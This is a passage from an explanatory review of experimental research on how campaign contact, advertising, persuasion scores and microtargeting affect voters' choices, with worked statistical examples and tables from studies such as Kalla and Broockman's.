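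Kalla and Broockman found three other campaigns in which researchers had measured an early effect more than once. The table shows all four, with standard errors in brackets.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate, visits | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Washington state legislature, visits | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |
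| State legislative races, mail | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Rick Perry for governor of Texas, television | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |

Each row alone is weak evidence that the effect fades. In Washington, for example, the drop from 5.8 to 1.9 could easily be chance. The rows are more convincing together: when more precise estimates get more weight, the average effect falls from about 4 points soon after early contact to about zero near the election, a drop of more than three standard errors. The average for late contact is 0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

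The early effects are less certain than the table suggests. All four campaigns had a statistically significant effect at first, and statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. Early contact can sometimes persuade people, but not reliably. Working America had also canvassed Ohio in late May and early June of 2016, and the estimated effect on the Senate race was half a point, with a standard error of 3. Another research team tested seven kinds of early advertising in a statewide race, from radio to Facebook, and none had a significant effect.

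The effect of late contact in Ohio is also harder to judge because Working America didn't randomize whom it contacted. The researchers compared how opinions changed among people the canvassers had reached and people they had not. This comparison is valid only if the two groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the canvassing.

Even with these doubts, timing matters for anyone who tests messages early and uses them late. A campaign that relied on the first survey of the Ohio canvass would have expected about six extra votes per hundred conversations in October, but would probably have gained none.

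### Party labels or old news

Kalla and Broockman think campaign contact can change a vote by telling a voter something new, or by reminding her of something she already knows so that it weighs more in her decision. They expect both to fail near a general election. By then voters have learned most of what they care to remember from the news, and the other side's messages remind them of competing considerations. The party label on the ballot also decides most people's votes. It has become more decisive because fewer voters now disagree with their own party on issues that matter to them.

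This explains why ballot measures, which carry no party label, are different. In North Carolina, after talking to people about the presidential and Senate races, canvassers left leaflets about the partisan race for governor and a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The estimated effect was about 9 points in the court race and 3.5 in the governor's race. The difference could be due to chance, and some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

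The party label can't be the whole explanation, though. In the August canvass in Ohio, the same canvassers talked to the same voters about the presidential and Senate races, both of which had party labels. The estimated effect was half a point in the presidential race and 5.9 points in the Senate race. A likely reason is that voters already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

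Broockman and Kalla (2023) later tested this idea directly in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, using four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election with 113,742 people and 291 messages. They found that information moved voters more when it concerned a candidate they knew less about. They conclude that voters behave partly as if they were updating an estimate, so a new fact changes their views little when they already know many others. The experiments measured survey responses, so they help explain the pattern but don't show how many votes a campaign could win.

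There is also some evidence that partisans are more open to argument than the party-label account implies. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes a survey experiment with 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Messages were no less effective when people learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. But people change their minds more easily about policy issues than about a presidential vote.

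These explanations imply different limits on what a better persuader could achieve. If party loyalty is the obstacle, even surprising information will fail in October. If voters have already heard the familiar points, new information about a candidate could still move them, but better phrasing of those points would have little effect.

### A canvass that may have backfired

A large experiment in Wisconsin shows that campaign contact can be worse than no contact. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2013) examines a liberal organization's effort to win votes for Barack Obama in October 2008. The organization chose 56,000 voters it considered persuadable, with an average support score of 48 out of 100, and randomly assigned them to receive visits, phone calls, mail, some combination of these, or nothing. Canvassers and callers read a script about the economy only to people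 who weren't already strong supporters of either candidate.

A survey firm then interviewed 12,442 of these voters. Support for Obama was about 1.5 points lower among people assigned a visit than among the rest, with a standard error of 0.9. Calls and mail made no detectable difference. The result for visits could be due to chance, but it makes a sizable benefit very unlikely. Among people who had voted in fewer than three of the previous nine elections, the estimated drop in support was 3.5 points, and chance is a less convincing explanation for that result.

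Canvassers reached only about 20% of the people they tried, so the effect on those they spoke to could be up to five times larger. That calculation assumes the visits changed nobody else's vote, which may be wrong because canvassers left a leaflet when nobody was home.

The visits also changed who answered the survey. Being assigned a visit made people who had voted in none of the nine elections 3.9 points less likely to respond, and people who had voted in four of them 2.9 points more likely. The visits seem to have put some people off politics altogether, including talking to pollsters, while making others more cooperative.

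This can make a useless treatment look effective. Bailey and colleagues showed this using turnout, which public records show for everyone. The visits had no detectable effect on turnout across all 56,000 voters, but appeared to raise it by 1.5 percentage points among survey respondents. The visits had made habitual non-voters less likely to answer the survey, so the canvassed respondents were more regular voters than the respondents they were compared with.

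No public record shows whom people voted for, so the researchers couldn't check the loss of support for Obama in the same way. They tried several statistical corrections for missing answers and got similar results, but each depends on assumptions about people who never answered. A placebo canvass reduces the problem because everyone in the comparison has had a visit, so only the content of the conversation could make one group less willing to answer.

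The voters in Wisconsin were also unusual. Each was the only registered voter at their address, and their average age was 55. They lived in a swing state during an intense campaign and had probably heard the same economic arguments many times. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* includes the experiment but gives little weight to its estimates for visits and calls because they are so imprecise.

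### One contact or a whole campaign

Most of these experiments measure the effect of one more letter or visit from a campaign on top of everything else voters see. A pollster quoted by Aggarwal and colleagues compared this to checking people's health after giving them a single potato chip.

Kalla and Broockman partly answer the objection that voters were simply saturated with campaign contact. If that were so, the first visit should work better than the tenth, and in 2016 most voters had no other visit. In their election-day survey, only 24% of the people Working America had not canvassed recalled anyone contacting them in person about the election, while 92% recalled television advertising. They also point out, in an article for the political science site Good Authority, that they found little persuasion in quiet, uncompetitive races. But they accept that many effects too small for an experiment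 to detect could add up.

In the 2020 digital advertising programme that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements over eight months. Most of the advertisements attacked Trump or promoted Biden. The programme changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.12. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats with registered Republicans, but party registration was missing for 72% of the voters, so they also used a modelled support score.

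The programme was meant to persuade, and turnout is an imperfect measure of persuasion. Trump's supporters may have stayed home because the advertisements lowered their opinion of him, or because they lost interest in the election. Any who switched to Biden would not affect turnout, since they still voted. The experiment therefore answers the potato-chip objection for turnout but not for vote choice.

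*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a whole campaign. The study recruited 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group of these participants for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Users in the Facebook comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

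Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge, donations, polarization or opinions of Trump. Undecided voters did not react differently from the rest. For another group of Facebook users, Meta removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted at people on lists, visitors to their websites, or users who resembled them. This was associated with slightly more votes for Trump, but the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Removing all political advertisements, including these, showed no such effect.

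By one classification, 46% of the presidential advertisements that users saw were meant to raise money and only 26% were meant to persuade. Campaigns mostly showed advertisements to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had already decided. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of the advertisements that campaigns bought in 2020, but weaker evidence about what the same money could have done if they had spent it on persuasion.

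Even this large study, with nearly 25,000 answers, was too small to establish whether the advertising was worth buying, though the return could have been excellent. Allcott and colleagues counted a vote for a user's own party as +1, a vote for the other party as −1, and anything else as 0. Seeing all the advertisements instead of none gained about 2 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. The campaigns had spent only about $1.39 per person, so the estimate works out at 14 net votes per $1,000. The data are compatible with anything from no gain to 30 votes per $1,000. An earlier study that Allcott and colleagues cite estimated about six votes per $1,000 for television advertising.

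### How small is minimal?

Researchers have argued about "minimal effects" since the 1940s, when early studies of voters concluded that campaigns changed few minds. Critics replied that rival campaigns might both persuade voters but cancel each other out. Randomizing individuals addresses this objection because an opponent who doesn't know which people are in the treatment group can't respond only to them.

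Researchers still disagree, partly because of studies of television advertising. HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds* reports that Warshaw, Sides and Vavreck analyzed more than 2,250 elections from 2000 to 2016. They estimated that a candidate gains 0.2 percentage points of the vote for every 1,000 ads run beyond the opponent's total, and that television matters much more in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. That difference fits the idea that voters learn most about candidates they hardly know.

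These figures don't contradict the field experiments. Kalla and Broockman had only two estimates for television close to a general election, −0.4 and 1.2 points, each with a margin of error well over a point, so neither study could have detected an effect of 0.2 points. Research that compares election results across many places can detect smaller effects, but it has to assume that the places with more advertising would otherwise have voted as expected. It also cannot easily separate persuasion from changes in who voted.

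Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that sizable persuasive effects are very unlikely in real elections. They say that studies finding larger effects often either can't account for campaigns' strategic decisions or take place when voters' party loyalties aren't fully active. Supporters of television advertising can accept this and still argue that an effect of 0.2 points is worth buying.

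Small effects can decide a close election, but only if the campaign reaches enough voters. According to HowStuffWorks, Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.7 points in 2016 and lost it by the same margin in 2020. Reversing such a result requires 0.35% of voters to switch sides. If a conversation near the election has an effect of 0.58 points, the losing campaign would have to talk to 60% of the state's voters. At 1.66 points, the top of the interval, it would have to talk to 21%. Canvassers in the 2008 experiment reached about one in five of the people they tried, so even talking to 21% would mean visiting practically every voter in the state. Mail reaches people more easily, but its average effect is 0.28 points, so mailing every voter would still not reverse the result.

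An AI system could make contact far cheaper, which would help a campaign reach more people but wouldn't make each contact more persuasive, though better messages might. The Good Authority article cites a precedent from efforts to raise turnout. Conventional reminders to vote increased turnout by only about 0.2 percentage points on average, while those that drew on psychological research, for example by applying social pressure, increased it by about 2 points. Kalla and Broockman think persuasion could improve in a similar way. However, most people already approve of voting, so it may be easier to persuade them to vote than to support a candidate they oppose.

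### When opposite effects cancel out

Visits could change votes and still have an average effect near zero if they win some voters and lose as many others. Kalla and Broockman found no sign of variation among the 29 estimates from late in general elections, but their test compares the average effects of different campaigns, so it can't detect gains and losses that cancel out within one campaign.

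In some of these experiments, contact did have opposite effects on different groups. In Wisconsin, the visits barely changed how many people answered the survey overall, but they made habitual non-voters less likely to answer and occasional voters more likely. The advertising that Aggarwal and colleagues studied left overall turnout unchanged but may have raised it among one candidate's supporters and lowered it among the other's. The leaflets about the governor of North Carolina seem to have won Black voters and lost white ones.

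The researchers could see these patterns because the people who reacted in opposite ways also differed in their voting history, support score or race.

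## How much voters differ in response, and the gain from choosing whom to contact

Many researchers have suspected that persuasion in general elections has large effects on some voters, even though its average effect is near zero. They have tested this mainly with survey experiments, which can include far more people than a canvass.

### Forty-nine advertisements

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements during the 2016 campaign. In each of 29 weeks from March to November, the polling firm YouGov recruited a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. In most weeks, each person was randomly assigned to watch one of two campaign advertisements, both of them, or only an advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would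 vote. In all, 34,000 people took part in 59 experiments.

On average, an advertisement moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points in the direction its sponsor wanted, with a standard error of 0.7. It moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

Estimates from 59 small experiments would differ widely even if every advertisement worked equally well. To separate true variation from sampling noise, Coppock and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis. In simplified form, it uses this equation:

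variance of the estimates = variance of the true effects + average sampling variance

The standard errors give the last term. Suppose each estimate had a standard error of 3 points and the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The variance of the estimates would be about 13, and noise would account for 9 of it. The remaining 4 would be the variance of the true effects, so their standard deviation would be 2 points.

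The real data also gave a standard deviation of 2 points for the true effects on vote choice. Coppock and colleagues call this small because it makes very large effects unlikely, but it is large compared with the average effect of 0.7 points. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −3.3 and 4.7 points, the best tenth of the experiments had an average true effect of about 4 points, and more than a third of the advertisements backfired. The estimate of 2 points is uncertain, though. A test of whether all the effects were equal gave a p-value of 0.07, so the data are just about compatible with no true variation.

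This spread is across experiments, which used different advertisements in different weeks. To see whether people differed, the researchers divided each sample by party and by whether respondents lived in a battleground state. The true effects in these smaller groups also had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the division added little variation. But both figures are rounded, and rounding alone could conceal a standard deviation of up to 2 points between groups who watched the same advertisement. The article reports a p-value of 0.96 for the test of whether the group effects on vote choice were equal, but its *Errata* correct this to 0.096. Effects on candidates' ratings did differ between groups (p = 0.0002), with a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the five-point scale.

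The table shows how the effect on vote choice varied with features of the voter, the setting and the advertisement.

| Comparison | Difference in effect (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats rather than Republicans | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Independents rather than Republicans | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Battleground rather than other states | −1.7 | 1.0 |
| Attack rather than promotional advertisement | 2.8 | 1.6 |
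| Outside group rather than campaign as sponsor | −2.3 | 1.3 |
| Each month later in the campaign | −0.9 | 0.4 |

Only the decline over time is statistically significant. Most of the other estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of 2 or 3 points.

Among Democrats, the estimated effect did differ by which side an advertisement favoured. Advertisements favouring the Democratic side moved Democrats' vote intentions 2.7 points in the intended direction (standard error 0.8), while those favouring the Republican side moved them 2.3 points against the intended direction (standard error 1.5). Republicans showed no such pattern. If the result for Democrats is real, a Democratic campaign's most responsive audience would be people who mostly intend to vote for it already.

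Field experiments are no clearer about independents, whom campaigns often regard as persuadable. Kalla and Broockman's *Online Appendix for The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact* estimates how Working America's canvassing affected voters who leaned towards neither party. The average effect was 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to 14.0. Adding independents who leaned towards a party changed the estimate to −0.1. Estimates for single races ranged from −31 to 51 points because the canvassers had talked to so few independents.

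Coppock and colleagues also point out how published research could exaggerate differences like these. If journals had printed only the statistically significant results for candidates' ratings, readers would have seen one large success in October and three advertisements that backfired. Theorists could easily have invented reasons for the contrast, when sampling noise would explain most of it.

### Repeating 27 experiments on different people

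If people respond very differently to a message, its average effect should change when researchers test it on a different kind of sample. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, used this idea to study 27 survey experiments from political science, psychology, public health and other fields. Researchers had run each experiment both on a nationally representative sample and on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The two samples differed considerably, but the average effects were similar.

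The average effects in the two samples could have matched because everyone responded in much the same way, or because people responded differently for reasons unrelated to whether they worked on Mechanical Turk. To decide between these explanations, Coppock and colleagues estimated the effects in 16 groups based on age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. If a message really worked better on, say, older people, it should have done so in both samples. But the groups with above-average effects in the first sample were mostly not the ones with above-average effects in the second. Within each experiment, the group estimates clustered tightly around the overall average. The researchers concluded that the averages matched mainly because people varied little in their responses.

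The researchers compared the effect on the same group in the two samples 393 times, and the difference was significant in 15% of cases, three times as often as expected by chance. But no group responded significantly in one direction in the first sample and significantly in the other direction in the second. According to a separate list of *Errata*, the analyses use 69,599 observations, and the article's figure of 101,745 survey responses counts some surveys several times.

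Many of the groups were small, and the analysis divided race only into white and nonwhite. Coppock and colleagues expect larger samples to reveal more differences, but argue that differences too small to show up in samples like theirs cannot be large. That argument is reasonable for a researcher asking whether a result generalizes, but less reassuring for a campaign whose conversations gain about half a point on average. If the campaign found a group with an effect of 2 points, each conversation with that group would gain four times as much.

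Experimental results also seem to depend less on who takes part than on how researchers test an idea. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* examines studies that randomly assigned people from one population to different experiments on the same question, such as whether competition affects moral behavior. In all 11 analyses, the effects varied between experimental designs by more than chance could explain, and by substantially more than they varied between populations. This is another reason to retest a persuasion score whenever the message changes.

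### What the two studies could miss

Both of Coppock's studies compare averages between groups, so they can miss variation that is unrelated to the characteristics the researchers measured.

For this reason, the advertising study's conclusion that "large offsetting effects" do not explain the small averages is too strong. The data make large offsetting effects between the parties unlikely but can't rule them out among people of the same party. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, because they chose to run many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

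Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix doubt that much variation in response remains hidden, because they found so little across the characteristics they could measure. Their doubt is partly justified, since age, education and party are related to many other traits. If personality strongly affected responses, for example, they would probably differ somewhat between these groups. But a response could also depend on something that none of these characteristics predicts, such as whether an advertisement about factory closures reminds a viewer of her brother losing his job.

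The political scientist Brendan Nyhan cited the replication study as evidence that varying effects are rare. Gelman replied in *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019) that all treatment effects vary and that the useful question is by how much.

Researchers can look for variation in response without measuring any voter characteristics. A message that raises some people's ratings of a candidate and lowers others' will usually change how spread out the ratings are, so researchers can compare the variances of the treated and control groups. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* (Nestler and Salditt, 2024) simulated several tests based on this idea and related ones, and all of them had low power in small and moderate samples. For a yes-or-no vote, comparing variances adds nothing to comparing percentages, because the percentage who say yes determines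 the variance. If 48% support a candidate, the variance is 0.48 × 0.52, whatever mixture of persuaded and repelled voters produced that percentage.

### What a persuasion score is worth

A campaign can calculate what it would gain from choosing whom to contact without knowing how much individual effects vary. Suppose it rescales its persuasion scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average effect of a conversation rises by b percentage points for each standard deviation, then:

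average effect at score s = overall average effect + b × s

Now suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the campaign contacts the top tenth. These people have scores above 1.28. Their average score is the height of the normal curve at that cutoff, 0.1755, divided by the share of people above it, 0.1. That gives about 1.75, so the advantage over contacting people at random is:

gain per contact = 1.75 × b

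The next table uses the average effect of 0.58 percentage points that Kalla and Broockman estimated for visits and calls late in a general election. At that rate, a campaign that chooses people at random needs about 170 conversations to gain one supporter.

| b (points) | Gain per contact (points) | Effect in the top tenth (points) | Conversations per added supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 69 |
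| 1 | 1.75 | 2.3 | 43 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.8 | 17 |

A modest score is therefore useful when the average effect is small. Even when b is 0.5, each conversation with a voter chosen by the score produces two and a half times as many supporters as one with a randomly chosen voter.

The party difference in the advertising experiments suggests how large b might be. If the electorate were half Democrats and half Republicans and the effect differed by 1.1 points between them, a score based only on party would have a b of about 0.5. In Nickerson and Rogers's deliberately generous example, the effect falls from 6 points in the top fifth of voters to −2 in the bottom fifth, which corresponds to a b of about 3.

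A more selective campaign gains more per contact but contacts fewer people. Contacting only the top 1% gains 2.67b per contact, while contacting the top half gains 0.8b. Measured across the whole list, the advantage over contacting the same number of people at random peaks at 0.4b, when the campaign contacts half the list. With b at 1, that is 0.4 points of the vote if everyone the campaign tries to reach has a conversation, and 0.08 points if only one in five does.

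Estimating b is about as hard as estimating the average effect, because the two estimates have the same standard error if a campaign fixes its score before the experiment and the effect does not change the noise much. In Working America's late 2016 experiments, the standard error of the average effect was about 1 point. With data like these, a campaign could probably detect a b of 3 but would usually miss a b of 1. Averages close to zero are therefore compatible with a score that would make canvassing several times as productive.

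### Weak predictions and small differences

Because b has two factors, a small b could mean either that voters hardly differ in their responses or that they differ greatly but the score predicts those differences poorly.

By definition, b is the slope of the line that best predicts individual effects from the score. A slope equals the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the rescaled score has a standard deviation of 1. Therefore:

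b = correlation between score and individual effects × standard deviation of individual effects

A randomized experiment identifies b because it identifies the average effect at each score. It only bounds the standard deviation of individual effects, so it does not identify the correlation.

If a message raises support in an electorate from 46% to 48%, the standard deviation of individual effects could be as low as 14 points, if the message repels nobody, or as high as 97 points, if it repels as many people as possible. If b is 1, the correlation is about 0.07 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The campaign gains 1.75 points per contact in either case, and it cannot tell from the experiment which case it is in.

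How much a better score could gain depends on the spread of individual effects. If new data about voters raised the correlation to 0.2, b would rise to about 3 points with the lowest possible spread and to about 19 points with the highest. An optimizer might therefore do far better than existing scores, but the poor performance of those scores is not evidence that it could.

### Working America's retargeting

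The most encouraging evidence about choosing whom to contact comes from Working America, the canvassing group whose average effects were close to zero. During the 2016 campaign, it used experiments in Ohio and North Carolina to look for groups of voters who had responded well. It then sent canvassers to more people like them and, Good Authority reports, stopped talking to voters who had reacted badly.

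Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, estimate that choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing them by polling, experience and intuition. For a Senate race in another state, they estimate a gain of 9.3. They give no margin of error for either estimate.

Their research article gives more detailed results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row is for leaflets and the others are for conversations.

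| Race | Before retargeting (points) | After retargeting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, president | 0.0 (−4.0 to 3.9) | 2.8 (0.3 to 5.2) |
| Ohio, Senate | −0.1 (−5.9 to 5.7) | −0.8 (−4.8 to 3.2) |
| North Carolina, president | −1.3 (−5.1 to 2.6) | −1.0 (−3.9 to 1.9) |
| North Carolina, Senate | 2.2 (−3.9 to 8.4) | 2.5 (−3.4 to 8.4) |
| North Carolina, governor | 3.7 (−0.8 to 8.2) | 3.5 (−0.4 to 7.4) |

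Only the estimate for the presidential race in Ohio rose noticeably. It may be the source of the 5.6 votes, because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, and twice the estimate of 2.75 is 5.5. The 9.3 votes are harder to account for, because the retargeted canvass in North Carolina had an estimated effect of 2.5 points in the Senate race, or a change in the margin of only 5 votes per 100 conversations.

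Even in Ohio, the evidence that retargeting helped is weak. The estimate after retargeting is significantly above zero, but the rise of 2.8 points has a standard error of about 2.4, so chance could explain it. The two estimates also measure different things. The first measures the effect that conversations in August and early September still had on election day, while the second measures the immediate effect of conversations in the last weeks of the campaign. Working America also did not randomize the later contact, which makes the second estimate less reliable.

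The size of the gain is another reason for caution. If canvassers had kept the top half of their list, a gain of 2.8 points would imply a b of 3.5, which is larger than in Nickerson and Rogers's generous example. If they had kept only the top tenth, b would be 1.6, which is easier to believe.

Kalla and Broockman warn that the favourable results could be statistical flukes. They also consider the Ohio race unusual, because Donald Trump took many positions at odds with his party's and Hillary Clinton said little in her own advertising about the economy, which Working America's canvassers emphasized. Few campaigns could copy the method, since it requires expensive experiments early enough in the campaign to act on the results. They are more optimistic in their article for Good Authority, where they estimate that the new targeting gained many thousands of votes, which would have cost many millions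 of dollars to win by other means.

### A leaflet that divided voters by race

The North Carolina leaflet is a clearer example of opposite reactions. It told voters that their Republican governor had cost the state billions of dollars by supporting HB 2, an unpopular law that barred transgender people from using bathrooms that matched their gender. In Working America's experiment, Black voters appeared to react positively and white voters negatively. The group had not expected this and removed many white voters from its lists in response.

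In a second round of measurements closer to the election, the leaflet again seemed to help the Democratic candidate among Black voters and hurt him among white voters. The repeated result makes the difference more credible than a pattern found in a single search through subgroups, though the second round was not randomized and some respondents may have had the leaflet in view.

The new lists should have improved the average effect, and Kalla and Broockman think the lists made a positive average effect more likely. But the estimated average was 3.7 points before the change and 3.5 points after it. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a real improvement could easily have gone undetected.

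The campaign could act on this difference because North Carolina's voter file records race. In a state whose file does not, it would have been much harder to turn the experiment's results into a list of people to visit. Canvassers could also leave the leaflet only at chosen homes, whereas a television advertisement with the same message would have reached the voters it put off.

### Mail to pro-choice voters in Oregon

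In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, many voters wrongly believed that the Republican incumbent supported abortion rights. Two pro-choice organizations surveyed voters to find those who called themselves pro-choice, then contacted a random selection of them by mail and phone to correct this belief.

Rogers and Nickerson (2013), in *Can Inaccurate Beliefs About Incumbents be Changed?*, report that the campaign lastingly corrected the beliefs of one-third of the participants who had been wrong, and that a sizable proportion brought their votes into line with their views on abortion. In Kalla and Broockman's analysis, support for the challenger rose by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). This was one of two significant results among the 29 estimates from late in general elections. Kalla and Broockman would expect about that many from chance and a mild tendency to publish positive findings.

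The organizations had a fact that would count against the incumbent for anyone who supported abortion rights. They could choose whom to contact by asking people whether they did, without a model of who was persuadable. The same fact might have made the incumbent more attractive to opponents of abortion, so it made sense to leave them out. But the experiment does not show how much the campaign gained by selecting pro-choice voters, because it included no one else.

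Kalla and Broockman doubt that many campaigns could repeat this success. It required an incumbent whose position was unpopular in the state and widely misunderstood, on an issue that many voters care about and find easy to understand. It also required each voter's own answer to a survey question, and most voters do not answer surveys.

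## What matching the message to the person adds

The two organizations in Oregon had one fact to share and chose who would hear it. A campaign with several messages can also choose which one each person hears. Studies disagree about how much this adds to persuasion, partly because they compare the tailored message with different alternatives.

### Tailored compared with what

Suppose a campaign has an economy message and a health message, and half of its voters are younger and half older. The table shows how many points each message moves each group.

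| | Younger voters | Older voters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy message | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Health message | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

If the campaign sends each group its better message, it gains 4.5 points on average. If it picks a message at random for each voter, it gains 3.25 points, so tailoring looks as if it adds 1.25 points. But sending the economy message to everyone gains 4 points without any knowledge of voters' ages. Knowing their ages therefore adds only half a point:

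value of tailoring = average effect if each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

Tailoring adds less when one message is much better than the other overall. Suppose the economy message's advantage over the health message is normally distributed across many groups, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows how much a campaign would gain if it knew the better message for every group.

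| Average advantage of the economy message (points) | Gain over a random message | Gain over the best single message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

In the bottom row, a study that used a random message as its baseline would report a gain of 2 points, although almost none of that gain would come from information about the voters. A real campaign would gain less than the table shows because it has to choose messages using noisy estimates.

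### What message testing gains by itself

Finding the best single message takes an experiment but no data about individuals. Hewitt and colleagues measured the value of such testing using an archive from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns. The archive covers 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents across 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The researchers had every experiment of this kind, so selective publication of successes doesn't bias the results. Each respondent watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

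The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect. If these effects follow a normal distribution, the best of ten advertisements will typically be almost 80% more persuasive than the average one. Because tests are noisy, a campaign that runs the advertisement that tests best will gain less than that.

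Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many more votes campaigns would gain by testing their advertisements. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, that each test respondent costs $2.50, and that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. A campaign with $1 million to spend would gain about 1,600 votes from testing, on top of the roughly 5,000 it would win without it. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,200 on top of 25,000, an increase of 61%. Campaigns would win the most votes by spending 10% to 13% of their media budgets on testing.

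These gains depend on every advertisement's effect shrinking by the same proportion between a survey and a real election, an assumption nobody has tested properly. Testing could favour the wrong advertisement if it makes a strong first impression that soon fades. Policy advertisements that did better in one test also tended to do better six months later, which offers some reassurance.

Campaigns can't easily replace the tests with general rules. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features such as tone, messenger and use of facts, but the features linked to larger effects in one election mostly weren't in another. An AI system that relied on general theories of persuasion would face the same problem.

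### Learning which message suits whom

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used the best single message as their benchmark in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, in 2022 the researchers showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The two policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) and a universal basic income. They then trained a model to predict which advertisement would work best for people with particular characteristics.

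In the second stage, the model was tested on more than 5,000 new people. Some saw an advertisement chosen by the model, some saw the single advertisement that had performed best in the first stage, some saw one picked at random, and a control group saw none. When the model used one characteristic, such as party affiliation, its choices were up to 70% more effective than the best single advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, brought no further benefit.

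This is good evidence that matching can beat a strong general message, but weaker evidence that more detailed matching adds nothing. Party affiliation may already capture most of what ideology or moral values would add. But a model that divides people by four characteristics also has to learn from much smaller groups, so it may have missed real differences. The gain from matching varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. In a real campaign, the gain would also depend on getting the right advertisement to each person and having reliable data about what voters think.

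Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, reports a larger effect from an experiment on 28 October 2020, a few days before the presidential election. The first 1,416 participants each saw one of five real advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model used their answers and nine characteristics, including age, race, ideology and interest in news, to predict which advertisement would make each kind of person like Biden least. The next 845 participants saw the advertisements the model chose for them.

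Among people with no party who had not yet voted, the share who disliked Biden was 8.7 percentage points higher when the model chose the advertisement, and the share who intended to vote for him was 7.1 points lower. There was no detectable effect on Democrats, on Republicans or on the sample as a whole. The result for vote intention was not statistically significant under a different statistical model. Jacobs-Harukawa didn't randomly assign people to the two stages. The switch between stages took less than an hour and the groups looked similar on measured characteristics, but people who answer a survey later in the day may differ in other ways.

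The experiment compared the model's choice of advertisement with a random choice, which could have inflated the benefit of matching. Jacobs-Harukawa adjusted for how often each advertisement appeared and attributed 98% of the effect to better matching. But this adjustment doesn't show how much matching adds over sending everyone the best single advertisement. In the example with two messages, the tailored campaign sends each message to half of the voters, as the random campaign does, so the adjustment would attribute the whole gain of 1.25 points to matching. The campaign could get 0.75 points of that gain by sending everyone the economy message. We therefore don't know how the model would have done against the best of the five advertisements. The experiment also lacked a group that saw no advertisement, so part of the gain could have come from avoiding advertisements that made some people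 like Biden more.

### Matching advertisements to personality

Campaigns and advertisers have also tried to match messages to psychological traits. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known study by Matz and colleagues (2017), which found substantial changes in behavior when appeals matched people's traits. Matz and colleagues ran advertisements on Facebook, inferred the audience's personality from the pages they had liked, and measured clicks and purchases.

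Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that these advertisements were not delivered at random. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform's system selects which members of that audience see each advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same group of introverts can therefore reach different people within that group.

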